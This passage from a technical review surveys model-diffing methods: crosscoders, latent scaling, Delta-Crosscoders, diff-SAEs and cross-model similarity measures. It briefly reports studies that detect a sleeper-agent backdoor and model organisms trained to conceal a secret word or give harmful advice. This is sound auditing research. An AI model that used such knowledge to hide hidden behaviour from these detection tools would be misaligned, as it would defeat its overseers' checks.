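| 0–0.1 | Base-only | Chat direction at most 20% as long as the base direction |
| 0.4–0.6 | Shared | Shorter direction at least 80% as long as the longer one |
| 0.9–1.0 | Chat-only | Base direction at most 20% as long as the chat direction |

Latents between the bands get no label. The cut-offs are conventions, and other papers choose different ones.

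Suppose a latent responds to harmful requests, with d_base = (0.1, 0) and d_chat = (0.8, 0.6). These vectors have lengths 0.1 and 1, so the relative norm is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95 and the latent counts as chat-only. When its activation is 3, it adds (0.3, 0) to the base reconstruction and (2.4, 1.8) to the chat reconstruction. If d_base were (0.9, 0) instead, the relative norm would be 0.55 and the latent would count as shared, although the cosine between its two directions would be only 0.8.

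Minder and colleagues found that, with the penalty above, most of the chat-only latents do not represent anything that fine-tuning added.

### When shared latents look exclusive

A crosscoder with this penalty (an L1 crosscoder) can label a latent chat-only even when the base model also has the feature. One cause is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak base direction. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model whenever it is present, and λ is 1. For each model, the loss is lowest when the latent's contribution is λ/2 below the true strength, or zero if the true strength is no more than λ/2. The crosscoder therefore learns contributions of 1.5 and 0, which give a relative norm of 1. The true strengths would give 0.875, which is outside the chat-only band. The missing 0.5 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

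The other cause is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, with strength 1. The feature is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 10. Two dictionaries could reconstruct this perfectly:

| | Three latents | Two latents |
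|---|---|---|
| Shared latent | 100 tokens | – |
| Chat-only latent | 20 tokens | 120 tokens |
| Base-only latent | 10 tokens | 110 tokens |
| Total penalty, divided by λ | 2 × 100 + 20 + 10 = 230 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Total number of activations | 130 | 230 |

The two dictionaries have equal losses, so the training objective doesn't favour the one on the left, which is more informative. In the dictionary on the right, the "chat-only" latent is specific to the chat model on only 20 of its 120 tokens. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, where a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity of 1.

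Decoupling may also explain a result in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary report by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. They found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for a base model and its fine-tune, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same features but making some of them rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder represented each of those features as two exclusive latents, one per model. Two apparently exclusive latents can therefore be a single feature that both models have but use in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't claim that this explains all of the symmetry. An independent replication on other models did not find the symmetry.

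### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK remedy

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which tests how well a chat-only latent would explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to. They find the multiplier β_base that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖β_base f d_chat − a_base‖². The solution is

β_base = Σ f (d_chat · a_base) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f²)

They compute β_chat in the same way from a_chat and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the examples above, the ratio would be 0.25 for the feature that shrinkage removed and 100/120, or 0.83, for the decoupled one.

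Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors and on the reconstructions separates the two causes. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio is high. With decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature, so the reconstruction ratio is high. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

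They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test. Some error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. Other researchers had trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and it had the same problems.

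The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which here ranks activations after weighting them by the sum of the two decoder lengths. Without a penalty on length, training no longer forces a weak base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent dictionary in the table needs 230 activations and the other needs only 130.

The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents labelled chat-only, but most of them passed the test. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms. At every threshold they used for the two ratios, more of these latents passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

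They also checked whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat contributions of a set of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The divergence with no latents added measures how much the differences between the two models' activations affect the output. The table shows how much of this divergence each set removed over the first nine response tokens they measured, where the models differ most.

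| Latents added from the BatchTopK crosscoder | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All | 78% |
| Half of the 3,176 with the highest relative norms | 50% |
| The other half | 6% |

In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling picked out the important ones, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents, but the relative norm could not identify them.

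Even the better crosscoder is incomplete. Adding all its latents removed 59% of the divergence over full responses, and the chat model's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the latents did. Fine-tuning can therefore cause changes that no class of latent captures.

### When sharing comes from the design

BatchTopK reduces the number of latents wrongly identified as exclusive to one model, but it favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent gets the place in the dictionary because its total reduction is 1.2, although the exclusive one reduces the error more in its own model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents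 but also more decoupling, and no more truly chat-specific ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same competition under an L1 penalty. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error twice, so its net benefit, when positive, is double that of an exclusive latent. In their artificial data, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features. They were more active when it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, probably because an exclusive latent must cover several features to be worth having when latents are scarce. In the real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

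Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features reduced the problem with the exclusive latents. The reserved latents have identical directions in both models and a lower penalty. In a comparison of a model with a sleeper agent made from it, about 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the hidden behaviour. Because the reserved latents' directions are equal by construction, this method can't show that those latents are shared.

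The more basic difficulty is that each latent has only one activation for both models. Suppose both models have a feature with direction d and strength 1 but use it on different tokens. The table shows three equal-sized groups of tokens and the best a crosscoder can do, in squared error, with a single latent.

| Tokens | Strength in chat model | Strength in base model | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
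| First group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The encoder averages the evidence from the two models, and both decoder directions equal d. The relative norm is exactly 0.5 and the cosine is 1, so the latent looks perfectly shared. But each model has the feature on only half of the tokens where the other has it, and the similarity between the feature's activations in the two models is 0.5. This disagreement ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction errors on the second and third groups, which the relative norm and cosine don't measure.

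*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a dictionary for several models selects its active latents jointly, those latents are active together in all the models by construction, so part of any measured agreement comes from the selection. To test for real agreement, a researcher has to measure the feature in each model separately, for example by using only that model's part of the encoder to select the active latents.

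### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

The preference for shared latents matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. A model trained to believe one false claim may differ from its base in a few rare activations, which hardly affect the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to such cases. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared features and add a term to the loss that uses only the other 80%:

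‖(a_tuned − a_base) − Σ f (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

This term rewards the non-shared latents for predicting the difference between the models' activations, even when that difference is small. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour. Some treated a false claim as true, one concealed a secret word, one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and others gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow topic of their training. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent could control the behaviour and the text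 that activated that latent most strongly fitted the behaviour.

| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

The advantage is large, but success partly depends on judging examples of steered text. The results for some models were also weaker than one would expect from the count. Steering affected the preference for cats only weakly and inconsistently unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

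Kassem and colleagues tested for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. This test is easy to pass, because the true difference between the activations is zero on every token. A model fine-tuned on neutral text would be a harder control, because its activations would change without it gaining any behaviour of interest.

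Some of the directions also steered the base model, which is the most informative result for feature correspondence. One organism had learned, falsely, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model correctly rejected this claim, but accepted it when steered along the recovered direction. A direction that controlled harmful advice in a fine-tuned model also produced harmful advice in its base. In these cases the base model's later layers already responded to the direction, so fine-tuning did not have to create the whole mechanism. But steering doesn't show that the base model ever produces the direction by itself. To show that, a researcher would have to find ordinary text that moves the base model's activations along it.

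### Training only on the difference

A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the activation difference a_tuned − a_base. If a feature has the same direction and strength in both models on a token, it cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available to represent what changed.

The subtraction also discards information that would help interpret the change. Suppose the feature "legal text" has direction d. If fine-tuning adds this feature, the difference is a positive multiple of d on legal text. If the base model already had the feature and fine-tuning extends it to medical text, the difference is a positive multiple of d on medical text. Both cases produce a latent with direction d, and the diff-SAE alone can't show whether the feature is new. The researcher has to check whether the base model's activations contain d on other text.

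A rotated feature can also look like a new one. If its direction moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the difference points along (−0.2, 0.6), which isn't the feature's direction in either model. A latent with that direction would be active whenever the feature is. A change that is the same on every token goes into the autoencoder's offset and never appears as a latent. This could matter a great deal, because Gröger and colleagues found that the average change accounted for most of fine-tuning's effect on the activations.

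| Method | New direction | Lost direction | Old direction in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Chat-only latent, if the feature is common or strong enough | Base-only latent, under the same condition | Can appear as a chat-only latent or disappear into a shared one |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Non-shared latent, even for small changes | Possible in principle, but the published tests looked only for gains | Can look like a new direction; steering the base model gives partial evidence |
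| Diff-SAE | Latent with the new direction | Latent with the opposite of the old direction | Latent with the old direction, active only where its use changed |

A redistributed feature would fall in the last column, and none of the methods identifies one on its own. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of crosscoders, which can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

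### Equal norms and unequal roles

A latent's relative norm is 0.5 whenever its two decoder directions have equal length, even if they point in opposite directions, as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) do. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that among latents with similar norms in a base model and its fine-tune, the cosine between the two directions was most often near 1 but varied widely, with some values below zero. Because the two models share coordinates, a low cosine suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the feature. Many of the low-cosine latents responded to a single token in specific contexts.

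The cosine has this meaning only when the two models share coordinates. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a crosscoder on two small models that had started from different random weights. They found many latents with similar norms but cosines near 0, and some with cosines near −1. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. That may be right, but the low cosines could also come from the models' unrelated coordinates.

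A feature with equal norms and a cosine of 1 could still affect the two models' outputs differently, because fine-tuning may have changed the later layers. A model can also represent information without relying on it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, but removing the directions they used changed at most 5.5% of the answers. This is weak evidence that the models represent information they don't rely on, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes may have found little that the models could use. Ognev and colleagues cite the study to support their objection to joint selection, but it didn't involve crosscoders.

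Most work on crosscoders has examined the exclusive latents, and Minder and colleagues say they left the shared ones relatively unexplored. The shared latents matter most for a question about correspondence. A latent with equal norms in the two models is a reasonable candidate for exact identity, but researchers still have to compare its direction, activation and causal effect.

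## Matching separately trained models with different architectures

Researchers can also compare two models without training a crosscoder, by using the trained models and, if available, a separate dictionary for each. Models with different architectures have unrelated coordinates, so they are harder to compare this way than a base model and its fine-tune. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B also differ in width, so the cosine between a direction from one and a direction from the other is undefined. They have different numbers of layers too, so it is unclear which layers to compare.

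Differences between tokenizers also make activations harder to match. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappiness" as a single token and another splits it into three, no single pair of activations represents that word. Researchers either compare only models with the same tokenizer or compare activations only at the last token of each prompt, where both models have processed the whole text.

Two main methods avoid these obstacles. The first pairs latents whose activations correlate on the same text. It needs no shared coordinates, but it requires a dictionary for each model and doesn't test whether the directions correspond. The second fits an alignment map and uses it to transfer directions, probes or whole dictionaries from one model to the other. It doesn't require a dictionary, but every result depends on the quality of the map.

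### What each similarity measure ignores

Suppose a researcher runs the same n inputs through both models and stores the activations in two matrices, X (n × d_A) and Y (n × d_B), where row i of each comes from input i. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean from that column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each model such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found. If the columns of Q_X are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of X, and Q_Y does the same for Y, then

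canonical correlations = singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y

The calculation is the same as for principal angles, but it compares lists of activations over inputs instead of directions in activation space. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions along which each model's activations vary least.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives more weight to the directions with the most variance. Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

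CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. If D_A(i, j) is the distance between inputs i and j in model A, then

RSA = rank correlation of D_A(i, j) with D_B(i, j) over all pairs of inputs

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis adds columns of zeros to the narrower activation matrix, then finds the rotation or reflection R that brings one model's activations closest to the other's.

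Procrustes distance² = min ‖X − YR‖², with RᵀR = I

The best R is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Grade of claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Whole-space similarity |
| CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | Whole-space similarity |
| RSA | Rotation, uniform scaling, and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order | Whole-space similarity |
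| Procrustes distance | Rotation and reflection, and uniform scaling if both matrices first get the same overall size | Whole-space similarity |
| Principal angles | The choice of axes within each subspace | Family-level correspondence, once a map has put both families in one space |

The first four can also support a claim about a family if X and Y contain only that family and the score beats the scores of control groups. None of the five can establish a one-to-one match, because rotations within the family don't change their scores. But Procrustes analysis also produces an explicit map R, which researchers can use to compare individual directions on other data.

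CKA and mean canonical correlation can differ sharply. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 10 and one with a variance of 1, and that the models match perfectly on the first and not at all on the second. The CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. CKA could therefore stay high even if a feature family that accounts for little variance were lost completely.

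CKA can also be too strict. Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations that vary equally in both directions, and model B has the same activations with the first coordinate tripled. CCA gives a perfect score, but CKA gives 0.78. Models with identical outputs can differ by this kind of stretch, so a low CKA doesn't show that two models represent different things.

### What unrelated models would score

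Each measure has its own chance level, which depends on the number of dimensions and inputs. A random unit vector in d dimensions has, on average, k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace. The overlap between two random k-dimensional subspaces, measured as the mean squared cosine of their principal angles, therefore also averages k/d. For two six-dimensional families in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.002, so an overlap of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a match. If the researcher first compresses the activations to 12 dimensions, the chance level rises to 0.5, and the same overlap would be no evidence at all.

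Fitted maps can also score well by chance. Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict one coordinate of model B from 2,304 coordinates of model A on 10,000 tokens. Even if the inputs are pure noise, the regression explains about 2,304/9,999, or 23%, of the variance on those tokens. On new tokens it does worse than predicting the average, and its variance explained is about −0.30. Researchers therefore have to test a map on held-out data, preferably whole documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other.

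Two independent sets of n random vectors have an expected CKA score of about d/(n + d) if both have width d and vary equally in all directions. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.80. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the score, but wider models can still score higher simply because they are wider.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score many times. If τ is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and s is the real one, then

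calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 thus becomes 0.2. Many studies report only the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also taking the best score in each shuffled run.

Beating a shuffled baseline shows only that the models' activations are related. Two models whose activations both vary with text length would beat it.

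### Pairing latents by their activations

Lan and colleagues took the first route. They ran 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text through pairs of Gemma or Pythia models. For each latent in one model's dictionary, they found the latent in the other's with the most strongly correlated activations. They then removed three kinds of pair:

- pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding
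- pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activated each latent most
- pairs in which several latents had the same partner

Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. Lan and colleagues put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, one per model, with paired latents in the same row, and computed SVCCA and RSA. Because the rows are latents rather than inputs, the scores measure whether the two dictionaries arrange their latents in the same way. As a control, they paired the same latents at random.

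For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though still far above the chance level of 0.0004. The arrangements of latents in the two layers therefore agree much better along their main directions than in the distances between individual latents. Middle layers had the highest scores, and the first layer of each model did not score above chance.

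Features with correlated activations were not always arranged similarly. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of around 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that this gap between activation and direction can occur within one model.

Lan and colleagues then tested feature families, such as the latents related to emotions. They compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The brackets show the average score after shuffling the partners within the family.

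| Family | Latents (Pythia) | SVCCA (Pythia) | Latents (Gemma) | SVCCA (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |

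All the families scored higher than randomly chosen groups of the same size. All except countries in the Gemma models also scored higher than they did with their latent pairings shuffled, so the specific pairings matter. This is good evidence for family-level correspondence, and it suggests that individual members partly correspond as well.

The shuffled scores suggest that the comparison kept only one dimension of each family. Two random lists of n numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.05 for 228 latents and 0.16 for 24. The shuffled scores in the table are very close to these values, whereas averaging over two dimensions would give about 0.08 for 228 latents. If this inference is right, a score of 0.83 for emotions means that the two families agree along one main axis, and the rest of their arrangement could still differ.

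These scores are also hard to compare with a same-model baseline. When Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on Pythia-70m with different seeds, matching layers had an average SVCCA score of 0.376. In a one-layer TinyStories model, the figure was 0.94 after filtering. The Pythia dictionaries in the seed test were trained on about 1% as much text as those in the cross-model comparison, so neither number is a fair baseline for the 0.70 or the scores in the table.

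A final control used a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. Its dictionary had very little in common with the trained model's, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that the similarity between trained models comes from what they learned, not just from the text. But only 2–4% of pairs survived in other comparisons that used dictionaries with similarly little training, which makes the 1% less striking.

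All of these models are transformers. An earlier paper, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a fixed-size running state instead of using attention. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and reported that most features were similar. They also found that Mamba's induction circuits, which continue a repeated pattern by recalling what followed it earlier, had a similar structure to those in transformers. One difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position later, so the parts of a circuit can act at different positions in the text even when the circuit does the same job in both architectures.

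### Fitting a map between models

Model stitching tests an alignment map by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in another. Chen and colleagues did this for pairs of models from the same family. For a chosen layer of the smaller model, they picked the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score. They then trained two affine maps together, one up to the larger model and one down to the smaller. If a and b are the two models' activations on the same token, training minimises

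‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α × (‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²)

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activations. The last two, weighted by α, encourage the maps to undo each other. The table shows the prediction loss on web text for each model alone and for the stitched models.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
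|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The most convincing result is for GPT-2, where the later layers of GPT-2 medium could use the smaller model's activations, after an affine map, about as well as the smaller model's own later layers could. Mapping from the smaller model to the larger one worked much less well for Gemma, where the loss was 39% above that of the larger model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models share features but that the smaller model limits what a linear map can recover.

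They also report that mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of shared features, because the test doesn't use the larger model's later layers. The two maps are also trained to undo each other, and any 512-dimensional space fits inside a 768-dimensional one.

The two maps also turn a dictionary for the smaller model into one for the larger. The new encoder maps an activation down and applies the old encoder, and the new decoder maps the old decoder directions up. For Gemma, the transferred dictionaries left 21–42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a transferred dictionary can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. For example, a dictionary from Pythia-70m can use at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160m, however well the maps fit. It will miss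 any feature that exists only in the other dimensions, so a feature's absence from the transferred dictionary doesn't mean the larger model lacks it.

Chen and colleagues found that semantic latents, which concern meaning, transferred noticeably differently from structural latents, which concern the form of the text. Some classes of latents with known functions kept their roles. An average over a whole dictionary can hide such differences, so anyone who wants to reuse a particular family should test the map on that family.

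### Layers that correspond in bands

Researchers usually pair layers by relative depth, for example the middle layer of one model with the middle layer of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that learns the correspondence from data instead. MATCHA predicts the activations in every layer of a target model from those in every layer of a source model. For each target layer, it computes a weighted average of the source layers' activations, with weights that depend on the input. It then maps the result into the target model's space, using the same matrix and small nonlinear network for every layer.

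They trained these maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The maps used only the last token of each prompt. They tested the maps on 300 new prompts by checking whether each mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

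They also took a probe that detects hallucinated trivia answers in the target model and applied it to activations mapped from the source model. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt retrieved, MATCHA | 83% | 85% | 81% |
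| Correct prompt retrieved, relative depth | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Probe AUC, MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Probe AUC, relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |

The retrieval scores show that the models' activations share a lot of information about which prompt they are processing, but not that the spaces have the same fine structure. A second measure compared each prompt's five nearest neighbours in the source and target models. MATCHA averaged between 0.41 and 0.43, which corresponds to about three shared neighbours out of five. The probe results are weaker still, although some of the errors may come from the original probe rather than the map.

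The learned layer map mostly preserved the order of the layers, but it combined several neighbouring source layers for each target layer. Limiting the trained map to one source layer per target layer made retrieval worse. This alone is weak evidence that the correspondence is many-to-many, because Sudakov and colleagues had trained the map to use all the layers. The relative-depth version also did worse, and it is a fairer comparison because they trained it with only one source layer per target layer from the start.

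Even so, the bands don't prove that a feature in one layer of the target is spread over several layers of the source. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information, and a weighted average of them may just be less noisy than any single layer. The nonlinear network is also flexible enough to compute a property that the source model represents only indirectly, so a successful transfer through it is weaker evidence of a shared direction than one through a rotation.

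### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their best-known evidence compares vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's space, and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model's. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of k neighbours for item i, then

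neighbour overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with vision models. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on the models' widths.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied their calibration. The correlation between a language model's ability and its calibrated similarity to vision models depended on the measure.

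| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. It calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Two later papers dispute how to interpret the contrast. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, is local and ignores the actual distances. To separate these two properties, they measured how many links two models share in their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, so it covers the whole data set, but two models can share links even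 if their distances differ. This overlap also grew with model ability after calibration. When they gave less weight to links whose lengths differed between the models, the scores fell and the growth weakened, for both neighbours and trees. They argue that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the minimum spanning tree adds much. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models. The tree score is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours.

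Shi and colleagues also question the calibrated CKA result. The chance level of the best score over all layers grows with the effective number of directions along which a model's activations spread, so the calibration can penalise larger models. For the first LLaMA models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right, since the answer depends on how the layers are chosen, and that has little to do with the hypothesis.

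A different objection is that the overlap depends on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024. The overlap between a vision model and a language model for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they let k grow to 1% of the items, the overlap stayed stable, so they conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse categories.

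Shi and colleagues reply that part of this drop comes from the measure, because a fixed k covers shorter distances as items are added. But pairs of the same kind, such as two language models or two vision models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same test, so the change of scale alone can't explain why images and text diverge so much more.

Researchers also disagree about whether the original trend continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that similarity to a vision model levelled off for recent ones when ability was measured by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to next-word prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough, so the short Wikipedia captions may explain some of the levelling off. But Koepke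 and colleagues found that agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and both papers report that image-text pairs still agree much less than pairs of the same kind.

As a reference, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed captions of photographs and compared the models' distances between captions within each category. The RSA scores were between 0.94 and 0.98, so separately trained language models can agree closely even on fine distinctions, at least in descriptions of everyday objects. But these scores average over everything the captions express, so they don't show whether a small family, such as the features for refusing a request, matches equally well.

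## Training one dictionary for several architectures

Matching latents after training leaves most of them without partners, partly because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. The alternative is to train a single dictionary on all the models at once, so that latent 500 is the same in each. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in vision models because searching for matches afterwards takes a lot of computation and gives no direct way to translate between models. With a shared dictionary, researchers could also describe each latent once and use that description for every model.

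The approach assumes that a small set of latents, active on the same text, can describe every model through a linear encoder and decoder. But training produces a dictionary with shared numbering whether or not the models have features in common, so evidence of correspondence has to come from tests that the dictionary could fail, not from the numbering.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

Joint training needs activations for the same piece of text from every model, even when the tokenizers split it differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare the next token from each model and, if the text differs, extend the shorter piece until the two match. They then keep each model's activation at the last token of the matched text. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", they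 keep the activations at "1989" and "9". This procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models. In 93% of cases, the matched text was a single token in every model. They kept 91–93% of each model's tokens. The discarded tokens included special symbols, spaces, and the earlier parts of split words. The dictionary therefore can't learn a feature that is active only on those earlier parts.

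### Who selects the latents

The designs differ mainly in which model's activations determine the active latents. In a Universal SAE, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latents for each training batch, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from them.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, object that this allows the models to use different latents for the same input. SPARC sums the encoder outputs of all the models and keeps the k latents with the largest sums. Those latents are active in every model, but their activation strengths can differ between models. On a set of captioned images, SPARC scored 0.80 for concept alignment, compared with 0.22 for the Universal SAE. Some of this gap follows from the design, because SPARC forces every model to use the same latents.

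Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE builds on SPARC but can also select latents from one model alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for each model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train a dictionary on a panel of models and attach new models to it later.

| Design | What determines the active latents | Where features of one model can go |
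|---|---|---|
| Universal SAE | One random model per training batch | No reserved place |
| SPARC | The sum of all models' encoder outputs | No reserved place |
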